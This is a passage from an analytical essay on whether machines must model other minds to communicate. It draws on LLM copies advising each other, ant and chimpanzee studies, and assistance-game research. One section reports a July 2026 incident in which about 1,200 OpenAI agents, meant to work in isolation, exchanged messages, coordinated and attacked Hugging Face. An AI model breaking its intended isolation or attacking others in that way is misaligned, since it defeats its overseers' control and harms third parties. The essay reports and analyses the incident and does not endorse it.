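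- Two instances decided whether to write advice for the test-taker, and only one of them knew that it was an identical copy.
- One instance judged whether the advice was useful.
- Three instances took the test, one without advice and two with it.
- Three instances marked the answers on a scale from 0 to 2.

Mukherjee and Chang reasoned that advice was pointless, because the copy had all of its adviser's knowledge and the model already scored almost perfectly on the test. The advisers could leave their answer blank, but they wrote advice in all 250 trials.

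| | No advice | Adviser not told it was a copy | Adviser told it was a copy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average length of advice, in characters | – | 2,918 | 3,049 |
| Average test score, out of 2 | 1.962 | 1.966 | 1.963 |

The advice made no real difference to the scores. The advisers wrote slightly more when they knew they were addressing a copy. The judge, which also knew this, called the advice useful every time. Mukherjee and Chang concluded that the model failed to understand the mind of its own copy.

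That conclusion is too strong. The prompt gave examples of helpful advice, such as looking for indirect clues to a character's feelings, and these might have led the model to write some. The test was also so easy that even excellent advice could hardly have raised the score. More importantly, advice between identical copies can be useful even if it contains nothing new. A model may be able to use a good method but not apply it until prompted, which is why instructions such as "check each step" can help. An adviser without access to the copy's past scores could therefore reasonably send a reminder.

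A better test would give two copies different information and penalize them for every word they exchanged, so that they did well only by telling each other just what the other lacked. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) describes a test that does part of this. Its models read about events in a room that some of the characters may have missed. They then learn that they themselves, a teammate or an opponent will have to name what is in a container, and they have to act accordingly. The teammate isn't described as a copy, but copies would also need to track who knows what. As the title indicates, the models had particular trouble representing their own mental states, and a copy that doesn't notice what it doesn't know won't know when to ask.

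### The messages of July 2026

Evidence from a much larger group of copies comes from the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 95% were instances of a single research model. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) contains a detailed analysis of what they wrote. (METR is an organisation that evaluates AI systems.)

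These agents still needed to communicate even though their weights were identical. Between 7 and 13 July they posted 37,386 messages sharing information or ideas and 19,261 questions or requests. They addressed 24,778 messages to particular agents. One newcomer announced that it had exactly the same task as an earlier agent, picked a name to distinguish the two, and asked for notes on the earlier agent's work, which it had not done itself.

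The agents also had to learn who was who. At first everyone posted in one place, and the list of messages grew too long to read easily. Some agents then set up personal mailboxes, and others copied the idea. One agent was about to send a reply to another's mailbox, but noticed that the other didn't have one and posted the reply publicly. Another agent posted under someone else's name by mistake and set off an unintended response. After this, at least 19 agents published cryptographic keys so that others could check who had written a message, and they sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

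Agents often understood messages that seemed far too short to make sense by themselves. METR suggests this may be because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. But this similarity didn't give them identical interests. Each agent had its own task, and some pressured others to risk failing theirs for the benefit of the group. One agent prepared an experiment that would have put its own task at risk, then cancelled it because it judged the benefit to the group too small to justify the risk.

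Some of this behaviour may reflect training. A researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, and names, mailboxes and signatures are familiar from human writing. METR also relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, and warns that this analysis contained mistakes and may have exaggerated how impressive the coordination was. Even so, the agents' names and requests show that they kept track of other agents as distinct sources of information. According to premise 3, a machine surrounded only by copies would have no reason to do this.

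### When the need to communicate would vanish

The calendar example shows what the need depends on. Let V be the loss if the second copy acts without the news, q the probability that it already has the news, and c the cost of sending and reading a message. The message is worth sending if

(1 − q)V > c.

If a wrong ticket costs £60 and there is a 20% chance that the second copy has seen the email, sending the message saves £48 on average, far more than the message costs. To work this out, the first copy must estimate q, and that estimate is already a simple model of what the second copy knows.

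The need disappears if q is 1, meaning that whatever one copy observes reaches the others before they have to act on it. It also disappears if V is 0, because nothing the second copy does depends on what the first copy observed. Identical weights guarantee neither condition, since they only allow copies to draw the same conclusions from the same information.

If sending messages took almost no effort, the copies would still communicate but might no longer need to model one another. Each could tell the others everything, much as an ant leaves a trail for any worker that passes. The agents in July tried something like this and soon found that there was too much to read. Sharing caches makes sending easier, but the receiver still has to find what matters in everything it receives.

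We can only speculate about how far such sharing might go. AIs that exchange memories and skills freely might merge into something like a Formic queen with many bodies. But easier communication also makes it easier for separate AIs to trade, which could remove the reason to merge. Copies that kept learning separately would gradually develop different weights, and would then differ in character as well as in what they had recently seen. Distance also limits sharing, because light takes about four hours to travel from the Sun to Neptune, so a copy there would always have some information that a copy near the Sun lacked.

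Premise 2 therefore combines two situations that have different consequences. If a machine's copies shared their entire state, they would give it no practice in dealing with other minds. Today's copies share weights but not contexts, so they regularly need to tell one another things. People also have to tell a model things, because they can't load their memories into its cache. Even copies that had stopped sending each other messages would still need to receive them from people.

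## Ants and chimpanzees: when signals do not get through

People can tell a machine something only if their signals reach it and it takes them as messages. Either condition can fail with animals. Humans have almost no way of telling an ant anything. A chimpanzee can see a pointing finger and will usually look where the finger points, but may still not use it to find food.

### Why people don't trade with ants

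Katja Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, disputes the usual explanation of why people don't trade with ants. That explanation, often used to argue that a powerful AI wouldn't trade with people either, is that the strong can take what they want from the weak. Grace argues that most of what ants could offer is work, which nobody can take from them by force. They could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, chase other insects off crops, or find out whether a pipe inside a wall is leaking. They could also leave a house so that its owner didn't have to kill them.

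Grace estimates what this work would cost. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, which costs about $3 if they accept sugar, so she guesses that a colony would work for $5 a day. Meat ant colonies take weeks to strip a carcass. If a colony needs three weeks for a 1.5 kg bandicoot, a small marsupial, it moves about 70 g a day. The crumbs on a small cafeteria's floor probably weigh less than a 50 g bread roll, so the colony could keep the floor clean for $5 a day. A human cleaner costs about $35 an hour and might sweep the floor in ten minutes, for about $6, so the saving is small. But Grace chose a job in which ants have little advantage, and they would have far more inside a pipe.

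According to Grace, people don't trade with ants because they can't tell the ants what they want or what they would give in return. She allows that ants may also lack the necessary concepts, or the memory to keep a commitment they made five minutes earlier. But the simplest bargains require little of either. If ants could understand that leaving the house would get them a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would gain. She concludes that the main obstacle to trade with ants won't apply to AI, because AI can communicate with people.

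A better channel would remove only one of the two obstacles in the ants' case. Ants follow scent trails, so somebody with the right chemical might lead them to the crumbs. The ants would get food and the owner would get a clean floor. But the scent would work like the log across the road, changing what the ants do without telling them anything. It couldn't convey a condition, such as "only after closing time", unless something in the ants or their colony could represent one.

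### Being able to talk is not enough

Dogs are a problem for Grace's explanation, because people can communicate with dogs, and dogs will work for food, yet people own them and don't trade with them in any ordinary sense. A dog trained to sit for a biscuit only has to connect the two, whereas both parties to a trade understand the offer in advance and can turn it down. If a dog refuses too often, its owner can breed from a more obedient one. In a much worse example from human history, slave owners could talk to the people they enslaved, and took their work by force anyway.

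Grace gives a good reason to doubt that weakness alone explains why people don't trade with ants, but she doesn't show that a powerful AI would choose to trade with people. Communication makes trade possible, though whether it happens also depends on what people can offer, whether they keep their agreements and whether the AI has an easier way to get the same things.

Grace accepts that people may eventually have little to offer. Ants can do many things that humans can't, but an AI might one day do everything that humans can. It could still gain from trade for a while, through what economists call comparative advantage. Suppose it can do 100 repairs an hour and a person can do 4. Hiring the person for an hour saves the AI 2.4 minutes, so it gains if the wage is worth less to it than 2.4 minutes of its time. But the person also needs land, food and power. If the AI could use the same resources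 to run a machine that saves it ten minutes, it would do better to take them, unless it feared reprisal or had some concern for people.

People could still offer to get out of the way, if that cost the AI less than removing them. This kind of bargain depends on whether they keep it. Suppose poison costs a householder $20 and the ants offer to leave for payment in advance. If some of them stay, the householder has to buy the poison anyway. With a probability p that they all leave, the most the householder should pay is

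20p dollars.

If each of a million ants independently had a one-in-a-million chance of staying, p, the probability that they all leave, would be about 0.37, and the offer would be worth about $7.40. An AI making an agreement with a whole country would face the same problem, because a few people might find the offer insulting and try to sabotage the agreement. Humans reduce this problem with contracts, police and governments that can make commitments for their citizens, but ants have nothing similar that a householder could use.

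Humans may also be unable to trade with an AI even when the two can communicate. Max H, in *Max H's Shortform*, points out that people pay OpenAI for access to ChatGPT but can't pay the model itself to do better work, at least not in a way that it understands and enforces. He asks what ChatGPT would even trade for. The obstacle here is that the model may want nothing for itself. It can still follow instructions, so premise 5 shouldn't treat instruction and bargaining as having the same requirements. An agent that needs help with its own task, as some agents in the July incident did, at least has something to bargain for.

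### Asking for things one has no concept of

Grace expects that even a vastly superior AI could make simple bargains with people, since an offer like "go over there and we won't kill you" needs few concepts. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* considers what the weaker side could ask for if it wanted more than that. He imagines that ants had somehow made humans serve the ants' interests, as ants understand them, and tells the story through seven fictional memoirs by those humans.

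In the first, humans build bridges for the ants and kill anteaters with spears. They do these jobs well but never study disease, so they don't know what to do when colonies start to die. In another, the humans' reward is the satisfaction of killing an anteater near a colony. They cover much of the land with anteater farms to release and kill more anteaters, and some of the ants get eaten. The ants couldn't have forbidden this, because they have no concept of an anteater farm.

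The other memoirs try to repair these failures, but each repair has a cost:

| What the humans may do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Study freely, but help only in the old ways | They identify a deadly fungus and do nothing about it |
| Give the ants information, but not act | They can report where food is, but can't explain infection |
| Take only actions that ants would recognise | They lead infected ants away, but can't use an antifungal |
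| Do anything that leaves the anthill unchanged | They fill the galaxy with defences, while the ants stay on Earth |
| Do what the ants would want if they understood | A council argues about this and sends some ants off at nearly the speed of light |

These humans recognise the ants' wishes and carry them out, so this failure differs from the one that the argument about machines predicts. The difficulty is on the sender's side, because even a perfect receiver can't recover an instruction that the sender was unable to think of. Conitzer doubts that the question in the last row has an answer, because an ant that could understand space travel would be a very different creature.

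Unlike the ants in the story, people can talk about their own ignorance, and can tell a machine to ask before doing anything they might object to if they understood it better. This leaves open what they would object to, but the machine can at least learn from it that their other instructions are incomplete. It also helps if the machine can explain its plans. Conitzer considers whether humans could follow such explanations with enough effort, which would make the comparison with ants misleading. He isn't confident that they could, and mentions that people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century of work on it.

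His examples therefore don't refute Grace. People might be able to agree with a superintelligent AI on a border, or sell it something, long after they became unable to say what they wanted it to do with the rest of the universe.

### Pointing at hidden food

Chimpanzees are a better test of premise 4 than ants, because the signal clearly reaches them. In the standard experiment, a person hides food in one of two containers and points to the correct one. Children learn to use this help at a young age, but many studies have found that apes choose almost at random.

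In *Chimpanzees are more skilful in competitive than in cooperative cognitive tasks*, Hare and Tomasello (2004) wondered whether the apes struggled with pointing because it was meant to help them. Chimpanzees rarely tell one another where food is, but they often compete for it. In one version of the experiment, a friendly person pointed to the container that held the food while looking back and forth between it and the chimpanzee. In another, a person competing for the food stretched an arm towards the container but couldn't reach it. The movements were similar, but the chimpanzees found the food more often when the person was competing with them.

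A chimpanzee that sees a rival reach for a container only has to work out that the rival wants something in it, because the reach isn't a message to the chimpanzee. *Apes’ and children’s understanding of cooperative and competitive motives* (Herrmann and Tomasello, 2006) therefore compared two signals that a person directed at the ape. It tested ten chimpanzees and two bonobos at Leipzig Zoo. One experimenter first let each ape take food from a table, while another snatched the food away. Each experimenter then hid a piece of banana under one of two cups, about a metre apart. The friendly one pointed to the correct cup, said "Look here" and looked back and forth between the cup and the ape. The unfriendly one held out her palm towards the correct cup, said "No, don't take this one" and turned away, which gave the ape a chance to steal the food.

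The apes found the food on 56% of trials when the experimenter pointed, which was not reliably better than guessing. When she forbade them to take the cup, they found it on 69%. Nine of the twelve did better with the prohibition, two did worse and one did equally well with both.

Herrmann and Tomasello explain this by the inferences each signal requires. An ape that understands a prohibition knows that the person wants to keep it away from a cup, and can infer that something good is inside. When a person points helpfully, their only aim is to tell the ape something, so the ape would have to understand that someone wants to inform it for its own benefit. On this view, apes know a good deal about what others want, and even about what they know, but don't expect anyone to share information with them. They can understand simple demands, but not a remark such as "I would like an apple", which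 leaves the listener to decide whether to help.

If this is right, premise 4 is incomplete. An ape can understand that a person has her own aims and still miss her message, because the ape has no notion of her motive for sending it. A machine could likewise have a detailed model of a person and still fail to see that she was trying to help it.

A simpler possibility is that some of the apes may have ignored the person and always chosen the same side. The food was on each side equally often, so an ape that did this would get exactly five out of ten trials right. Nine of the twelve apes got that score with the helpful point, whereas only about three would be expected to if all twelve had guessed at random. Two others chose correctly on 90% of trials, so at least some apes could use the point.

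### Upbringing, attention and the position of the hand

Herrmann and Tomasello also tested 48 toddlers with a toy in place of the food. At 18 months, the children, like the apes, did better than chance with the prohibition but not with the helpful point. At 24 months, they showed the opposite pattern. The older children may have found the prohibition intimidating, since some who had opened the right box refused to take the toy. The younger ones may have found the point hard because the adult left the room afterwards. In an earlier experiment, where the adult kept pointing, children of that age had followed the point successfully. A low score therefore doesn't always show that somebody failed to understand a message, since they may have understood and obeyed it, or forgotten it before choosing.

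A larger study found nearly the opposite of the Leipzig result. MacLean and Hare (2015), in *Bonobos and chimpanzees exploit helpful but not prohibitive gestures*, tested 20 chimpanzees and 20 bonobos at two African sanctuaries. In most of their experiments, the apes could see two pieces of banana but could have only one. A helpful person pointed to the piece they could have, and an unfriendly person pointed to the piece they couldn't. In another experiment, the food was hidden and a helpful person pointed to where it was. The last column of the table converts each score into how often the apes chose the place the person indicated.

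| Experiment | Gesture | Correct | Chose the indicated place |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Herrmann and Tomasello, hidden food | Helpful, from 80–100 cm | 56% | 56% |
| | Forbidding, from 80–100 cm | 69% | 69% |
| MacLean and Hare, visible food | Helpful, from 5 cm | 69% | 69% |
| | Forbidding, from 5 cm | 42% | 58% |
| MacLean and Hare, hidden food | Helpful, from 5 cm | 73% | 73% |
| MacLean and Hare, visible food | Helpful, from 25 cm | 57% | 57% |
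| | Forbidding, from 25 cm | 46% | 54% |
| MacLean and Hare, visible food | Helpful, hand at the chest | 49% | 49% |
| | Forbidding, hand at the chest | 47% | 53% |

The forbidden cup held the food in Leipzig but not in the sanctuaries, so an ape that went wherever the gesture drew its attention would succeed in the first study and fail in the second. The last column fits this explanation quite well, since the apes tended to choose the indicated place when the hand was near it, whatever the person meant. The effect weakened as the hand moved away and disappeared when the person pointed from the chest. But attention to the hand can't explain why the Leipzig apes did better with the prohibition than with the point, because both gestures came from the same distance. The angry tone may have made them pay more attention. Hare and Tomasello had found that competition also improved chimpanzees'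 performance on a task that involved no communication. Herrmann and Tomasello accept that competition may engage apes more deeply, and regard this as part of what they are trying to explain.

Upbringing may matter as much. Human surrogate mothers had raised most of the sanctuary apes for several years, so these apes had probably seen many helpful gestures. Most had also taken part in earlier experiments of this kind. Other apes with long experience of people have sometimes done as well as human infants in basic tests. The psychologist David Leavens and others have long argued that researchers who compare apes with children can mistake differences in upbringing for differences between species.

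Laboratory experience doesn't seem to have the same effect. Many of the Leipzig apes had been through dozens of trials with helpful gestures and had seen where the food was after each one, yet as a group they did no better than chance. Either early experience has a special role, or the sanctuary apes succeeded mainly because the hand was so close to the food.

Dogs do better than chimpanzees in these experiments, but wolves do not do well, which suggests that breeding has made a difference. Herrmann and Tomasello note, however, that a dog may take pointing as a command to go somewhere rather than as information about where the food is. To test this, researchers could let a dog watch food go into the left cup and then point to the right cup. A dog that took the gesture as information could weigh it against what it had seen, while one that took it as a command would have a reason to go right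 anyway.

Researchers also disagree about whether chimpanzees know what others can see, and Herrmann and Tomasello's explanation partly relies on the claim that they do. An experiment reported in 2000 seemed to show that a subordinate chimpanzee prefers food that a dominant rival can't see. In *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002) tried to reproduce this in eight experiments. The subordinates did get more of the hidden food, but Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli couldn't reproduce the evidence that they chose it because the rival couldn't see it. They could have got more of it simply because the rival took the visible food.

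The broad claim that apes understand hostile signals better than helpful ones is therefore doubtful. MacLean and Hare found better support for a narrower claim, that apes follow the direction of a gesture more often than they use it. When the food was hidden and the hand was close by, the apes whose eyes the cameras could follow looked first at the correct container on 89% of the trials in which they looked at either. After looking there first, they chose it only 78% of the time. On the remaining trials, the signal had reached them but they did not act on it. They may not have seen it as a message, or they may have been distracted or preferred one side.

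### How much mind modelling does a message need?

Premise 4 holds that a receiver must represent a sender who means something. How demanding this is depends on the theory of communication behind it. On a strict reading of Grice, an ape that understands a helpful pointing gesture has to think something like "she intends me to recognise that she intends me to look in the left cup". This thought places her intention inside the ape's recognition, which is itself inside another of her intentions.

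Small children are the main difficulty for the strict reading. Two-year-olds in Herrmann and Tomasello's study used a helpful pointing gesture to find a toy, but most three-year-olds fail the false-belief test, which seems to require simpler thoughts about other minds than the strict reading does. Perhaps two-year-olds understand more than that test reveals. If not, people can recognise a message before they can have such complicated thoughts about intentions.

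The philosopher Richard Moore has defended a less demanding version of Grice's account. The sender has to want a response and address the signal to somebody, for example by catching their eye or calling their name. The receiver has to notice that the signal is for them and work out what response the sender wants. Both need some understanding of goals and attention, but neither has to think about intentions to have other intentions recognised. Chimpanzees probably have much of this understanding. On Moore's account, a chimpanzee could realise that a person was addressing it and still not know what she meant.

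Ruth Millikan, also a philosopher, explains what signals mean by their history. A bee's dance means that nectar is in a certain place because dances that matched the location of nectar helped earlier bees find it, which is why bees still dance and others still respond. The dancer and the bees that respond don't have to think about each other's minds. Millikan treats much of human speech in a similar way. Someone who is told that it is raining normally thinks about the rain, much as if they had seen it, and not about the speaker's intentions.

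The three accounts would require different things of a machine that saw the woman waving her jacket beside the road:

| Account | What the machine must represent |
|---|---|
| Grice, read strictly | That she wants it to stop, and wants it to recognise this and stop partly for that reason |
| Moore | That she is addressing it and wants it to stop |
| Millikan | That waving of this kind calls for stopping, which it has learned because stopping worked out well before |

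Millikan's account explains the sanctuary apes and the dogs well, since years of contact with people or generations of breeding could have established a response to pointing. It is harder to apply to the Leipzig apes that took the forbidden food. They did the opposite of what the signal was meant to make them do, so they seem to have used it as evidence of what the person was trying to protect. But they could have learned from a lifetime with keepers that forbidden things are often worth having.

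A machine could quickly learn that pointing shows where food is. Suppose it starts out thinking it 1,000 times more likely that pointing has nothing to do with food than that pointing always shows where food is. The food would turn up where the person points every time if pointing shows its location, but only half the time if pointing is unrelated. Each trial in which the food does turn up there doubles the odds that pointing shows its location. After ten such trials the two hypotheses are about equally likely, and after twenty the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of following the finger. The Leipzig apes had more practice than this and didn't learn to follow it reliably, which suggests that they failed to connect the gesture with the result or were attending to something else. A machine that considered the right hypothesis and remembered every trial wouldn't have their problem, even if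 it had no concept of being helped.

Moore's account requires more, but not much more than the programs that detect agents already do. Orseau and colleagues' observer would need to add goals that involve itself to its list, and to notice when somebody was addressing it. It would then have an individual representation of the sender, though a very simple one.

The argument about machines therefore works only if "recognise a message" means the same thing in premises 4 and 5. On the strict reading of Grice, premise 4 is plausible, but premise 5 is probably false, because two-year-olds and perhaps dogs take instructions without such elaborate thoughts. If the phrase means responding correctly to signals, premise 5 is more plausible, but premise 4 is false, as AIXI showed. Moore's version suits the argument best, since bargains seem to need a party who wants something. But on that version the machine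 needs only a sense of who is addressing it and what they want, which it could acquire by dealing with people.

Richer mind modelling becomes useful when a message is wrong. Suppose a woman puts a robot's spare battery in the left cup and leaves the room, and somebody moves it to the right cup. When she returns, she points to the left cup. A robot that has only learned to follow pointing will look there, find nothing, and perhaps trust her less, as if she had lied. A robot that keeps track of what she has seen can take the battery from the right cup, tell her that somebody moved it, and go on trusting her.

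## Assistance games: machines built to read human behaviour as a message

A robot that needs its spare battery has a reason to work out what the person pointing at a cup believes. Designers can give a machine a more general reason by making its success depend on something that only a person knows. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. Researchers now often call this an assistance game.

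Assistance games grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a person's goals by watching her act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two problems with using this method to teach robots what people want. A robot that adopted the goals it inferred would watch people in the morning and learn to want coffee for itself. And a person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible doesn't show the robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do if the pot has been on the hot plate too long.

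### How the game works

The game starts with a randomly chosen situation and goal. The human learns the goal, while the robot knows only how likely each possible goal was. In each round, both see the current situation and choose an action, and each sees what the other did. Their actions lead to a new situation and earn them both the same reward, which depends on the goal. The robot isn't told the rewards, so it can learn about the goal only from what the human does.

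In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The human first makes two items, and then the robot makes either 50 of each kind or 90 of one kind.

A robot that ignored the human would do best to make 50 of each, which is worth 50 whatever θ is. If the human makes two of whichever item she prefers, a robot that watches her can make 90 of that item, which is worth 67.5 on average. The robot therefore has an incentive to learn what this person wants, even though nobody gave it a separate goal of paying attention to people.

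The human also does better if she considers what the robot will infer. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she likes staples slightly more. The robot expects her simply to make whichever she likes more.

| Human makes | Value of her items | Robot makes | Value of the robot's items | Total |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

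By making one of each, she loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.10 on the robot's, so the choice that best informs the robot can differ from the one that maximises the value of her own items. A human who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. In the best joint strategy, she does so whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. At the lower limit, making only staples is worth 92(1 − θ) in total, which equals the 51 from making both.

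Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same in a simulation where a robot watched a person steer across a grid and then had to collect rewards by itself. When the simulated person went straight to the best spot and stayed there, the robot learned little except where that spot was. When the person visited both good areas, the robot got a much better idea of what was valuable. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of rewards, demonstrations designed to teach did better on all three measures.

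The best joint strategy depends on the human and the robot agreeing on it before the game begins, but nobody can program the human to follow it. The robot also has a reason to watch her only while it is unsure of the goal. If it becomes certain of the wrong goal, or assigned the true goal zero probability at the start, nothing she does can correct it.

### What recognising a speaker adds

A robot could do all this without treating anything as a message. If a person makes two staples because she likes staples, the robot learns about her much as Dennett's Earthling learned from Mrs Gardner's telephone call. It can learn more if she chooses her action partly because of what the robot will infer from it, and the robot takes this into account.

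A simple guessing game shows how much this can add. A speaker has one of three objects in mind: a blue square, a blue circle or a green square. She must describe it truthfully in one word, and she says "blue". A listener then has to guess which object she means.

1. A literal listener rules out the green square and gives each blue object a probability of 0.5. On hearing "square", this listener would give each of the two squares 0.5. "Circle" would identify the blue circle for certain, and "green" the green square.
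2. A helpful speaker chooses each word in proportion to the probability that the literal listener would then give to the right object. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" both score 0.5, so she says each of them half the time. For the blue circle, "blue" scores 0.5 and "circle" scores 1, so she says "blue" one third of the time.
3. A listener who models this speaker compares the two chances of hearing "blue", which are 1/2 for the square and 1/3 for the circle. Dividing each by their sum, 5/6, gives the blue square a probability of 0.6 and the blue circle 0.4.

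*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives general equations for this kind of reasoning, in which speaker and listener keep adjusting to each other. Repeating the second and third steps moves the probabilities towards 2/3 and 1/3.

The extra information comes from a word that the speaker could have used but didn't, so it depends on which words she knows. If she doesn't know the word "circle", "blue" is her only word for the blue circle. The same calculation now gives the circle a probability of 2/3 and the square 1/3, so "blue" more likely means the circle when she says it, and the square when a speaker who knows "circle" says it. A listener that deals with several speakers will do better if it keeps track of each one's vocabulary, which is a reason to have the individual representations that premise 3 says a machine would lack.

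### Robots that expect to be taught

In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) applied this reasoning to assistance games. Their "pedagogic" human considers what the robot will learn from her actions, and their "pragmatic" robot interprets her actions on the assumption that she does so. This comes close to recognising a communicative intention. The robot assumes from the start that the person wants to inform it, an assumption that apes may lack on Herrmann and Tomasello's account.

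In one simulation, a cook wants soup but the robot thinks she wants salad, and she can't or won't tell it otherwise. Both meals need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. Salad also needs spinach, while soup needs the tomatoes puréed, which only the robot can do. On her second turn, the cook waits. A literal robot assumes that she acts as if it already knew the recipe, and it fails to infer that she wants soup. A pragmatic robot sees the same actions but expects them to communicate what she wants. It infers that she wants soup, because if she wanted salad she would have added spinach to make this clear.

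Fisac and colleagues also tested games with four recipes. They varied how reliably the simulated cook chose good actions.

| Cook's reliability | Success with a literal robot | Success with a pragmatic robot |
|---|---:|---:|
| Low | 24% | 29% |
| Medium | 38% | 70% |
| High | 46% | 97% |
| Perfect | 71% | 100% |

The table exaggerates how much the robot's interpretation contributes, because the cook changed too, ignoring the robot's beliefs in the first column and taking account of them in the second. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a much faster way to compute the strategies and saw the same pattern of teaching and interpretation in larger games.

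A robot can know that a person is sending a message without knowing what it means. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person who can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Matching the colours seems natural, but the opposite convention works equally well if both sides expect it. People usually settle on whichever option stands out to them. A robot with a different history might need to learn what stands out to people.

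### When the human isn't teaching

Expecting to be taught can also mislead a robot. Milli and Dragan describe a robot that knows it may use the pavement and has to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. Suppose it begins with even odds and sees a person take the pavement. If grass is allowed, a literal human takes either route half the time, so the robot should raise its probability that grass is forbidden to 2/3. A teaching human would always cross the grass to show that it was allowed, so a robot that expects teaching becomes certain that grass is forbidden. If grass is in fact allowed and the person just happened to take the pavement, the robot has learned something false and can't easily unlearn it.

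Milli and Dragan proved that this mistake is at least as costly as the opposite one in any game where both sides receive the same payoff. Writing U for that payoff, they get

```
U(teaching human, pragmatic robot) ≥ U(teaching human, literal robot)
                                   ≥ U(literal human, literal robot)
                                   ≥ U(literal human, pragmatic robot)
```

Each line follows from a definition. The first holds because the pragmatic robot is the best partner for a teaching human, the second because a teaching human does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal human does, and the third because the literal robot is the best partner for a literal human.

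Whether the literal robot is the better choice overall depends on how common teaching is, so the proof alone doesn't establish it. If the pragmatic robot scored 5 points higher than the literal robot with people who teach and 15 points lower with people who don't, it would be the better choice when more than three quarters of people teach.

Milli and Dragan then used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved across a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or took away two points, so the robot had eight possibilities to choose from. In one condition, participants were simply asked to score points. In the other, they knew that a learner would see their route and that they would be paid according to how well the learner did. These participants tended to visit more of the safe colours and sometimes moved in loops over them.

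The pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. More surprisingly, it did no better than the literal robot even with people who were trying to teach. It was slightly less accurate, though the difference could have been due to chance. The pragmatic robot did outperform the literal one with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, as it had in the cooking game. The cooking result is therefore weak evidence of how such a robot would do with real people.

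Part of the explanation is that people don't all teach in the same way. The literal model fitted 30% of the would-be teachers better than the teaching model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pragmatic robot was still more accurate, so real people must also have departed from the model in ways nobody had identified.

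### Better predictions can give worse inferences

Giving the robot a more accurate model of people may not solve this. Milli and Dragan proved that a model can be better at predicting what people do and worse at inferring what they want. Their example uses abstract symbols, but it could describe somebody who wants either tea or coffee. Suppose a robot has these nine observations:

| What she wanted | Took out the teapot | Filled the kettle | Ground beans |
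|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tea | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Coffee | 0 | 2 | 4 |

In one model, a person who wants coffee grinds beans two thirds of the time and fills the kettle one third of the time, which is correct. The other model reverses these proportions. Both are accurate for a person who wants tea. The observed actions are four times as likely under the first model as under the second, so the first is the better predictor.

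What she wants is in doubt only when she fills the kettle. If the robot assumes that tea and coffee are equally common, the first model then gives coffee a probability of 1/2, and the second gives it 2/3. She wanted coffee on two of those three occasions, so the second model does better, giving the three correct answers a joint probability of 4/27 (about 0.15), compared with 1/8 for the first.

The second model does better only because one of its errors offsets another. Coffee was actually twice as common as tea in the data, and a robot that knew this would do better with the first model. But a real robot will often be wrong about several things at once, so correcting one error could make its inferences worse.

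### Building houses in Minecraft

Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰, each a different house, in a version of the building game Minecraft. A person sees the plan of a house and starts building it, and an assistant that can't see the plan has to help. Both can only move, place blocks and break blocks. Both players gain one point for each correct change to the building and lose one for each incorrect change.

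An assistant trained with PPO, a standard learning method, failed in this game even though it received the shared reward. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. It helped a little more when it was rewarded only for its own actions, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant might stop the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

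PPO's failure bears on the distinction between motive and means in premise 3. The assistant had a strong motive to work out what the person wanted, but PPO didn't teach it how. AssistanceZero, which succeeded, trains separate parts of one network to predict the finished house, predict the person's next action, choose the assistant's own action and estimate how well things will turn out. In training, it uses the predictions to search through possible sequences of moves, much as a chess program does. So the researchers had to supply some of the means as well as the motive.

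Training the assistant also required a simulated person for it to work with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions, half of them with help from an experienced player. They then compared several ways of simulating a person. In the table, a lower prediction error means the simulation assigned a higher probability to what real people did.

| Simulated person | Prediction error | House finished after 10 minutes |
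|---|---:|---:|
| Trained by PPO to earn reward | 12.23 | 99% |
| Trained by AlphaZero to earn reward | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitated real people | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitated real people and planned ahead | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The simulated builders that only pursued reward were too good at the game and quite unlike people, so Laidlaw and colleagues chose the one that combined imitation with planning. They compared the resulting assistant with two others. One acted when it was confident of the person's next move, like an autocomplete program. The other was the same autocomplete-style assistant after further training to imitate the experienced helper. Real people then built the same house several times with different assistants and rated each one's helpfulness from 1 to 5.

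| Assistant | Actions by simulated person | Share of house built by assistant | Rating by real people |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Autocomplete | 240 | 2.3% | – |
| Imitated a human helper | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| Trained in the assistance game | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

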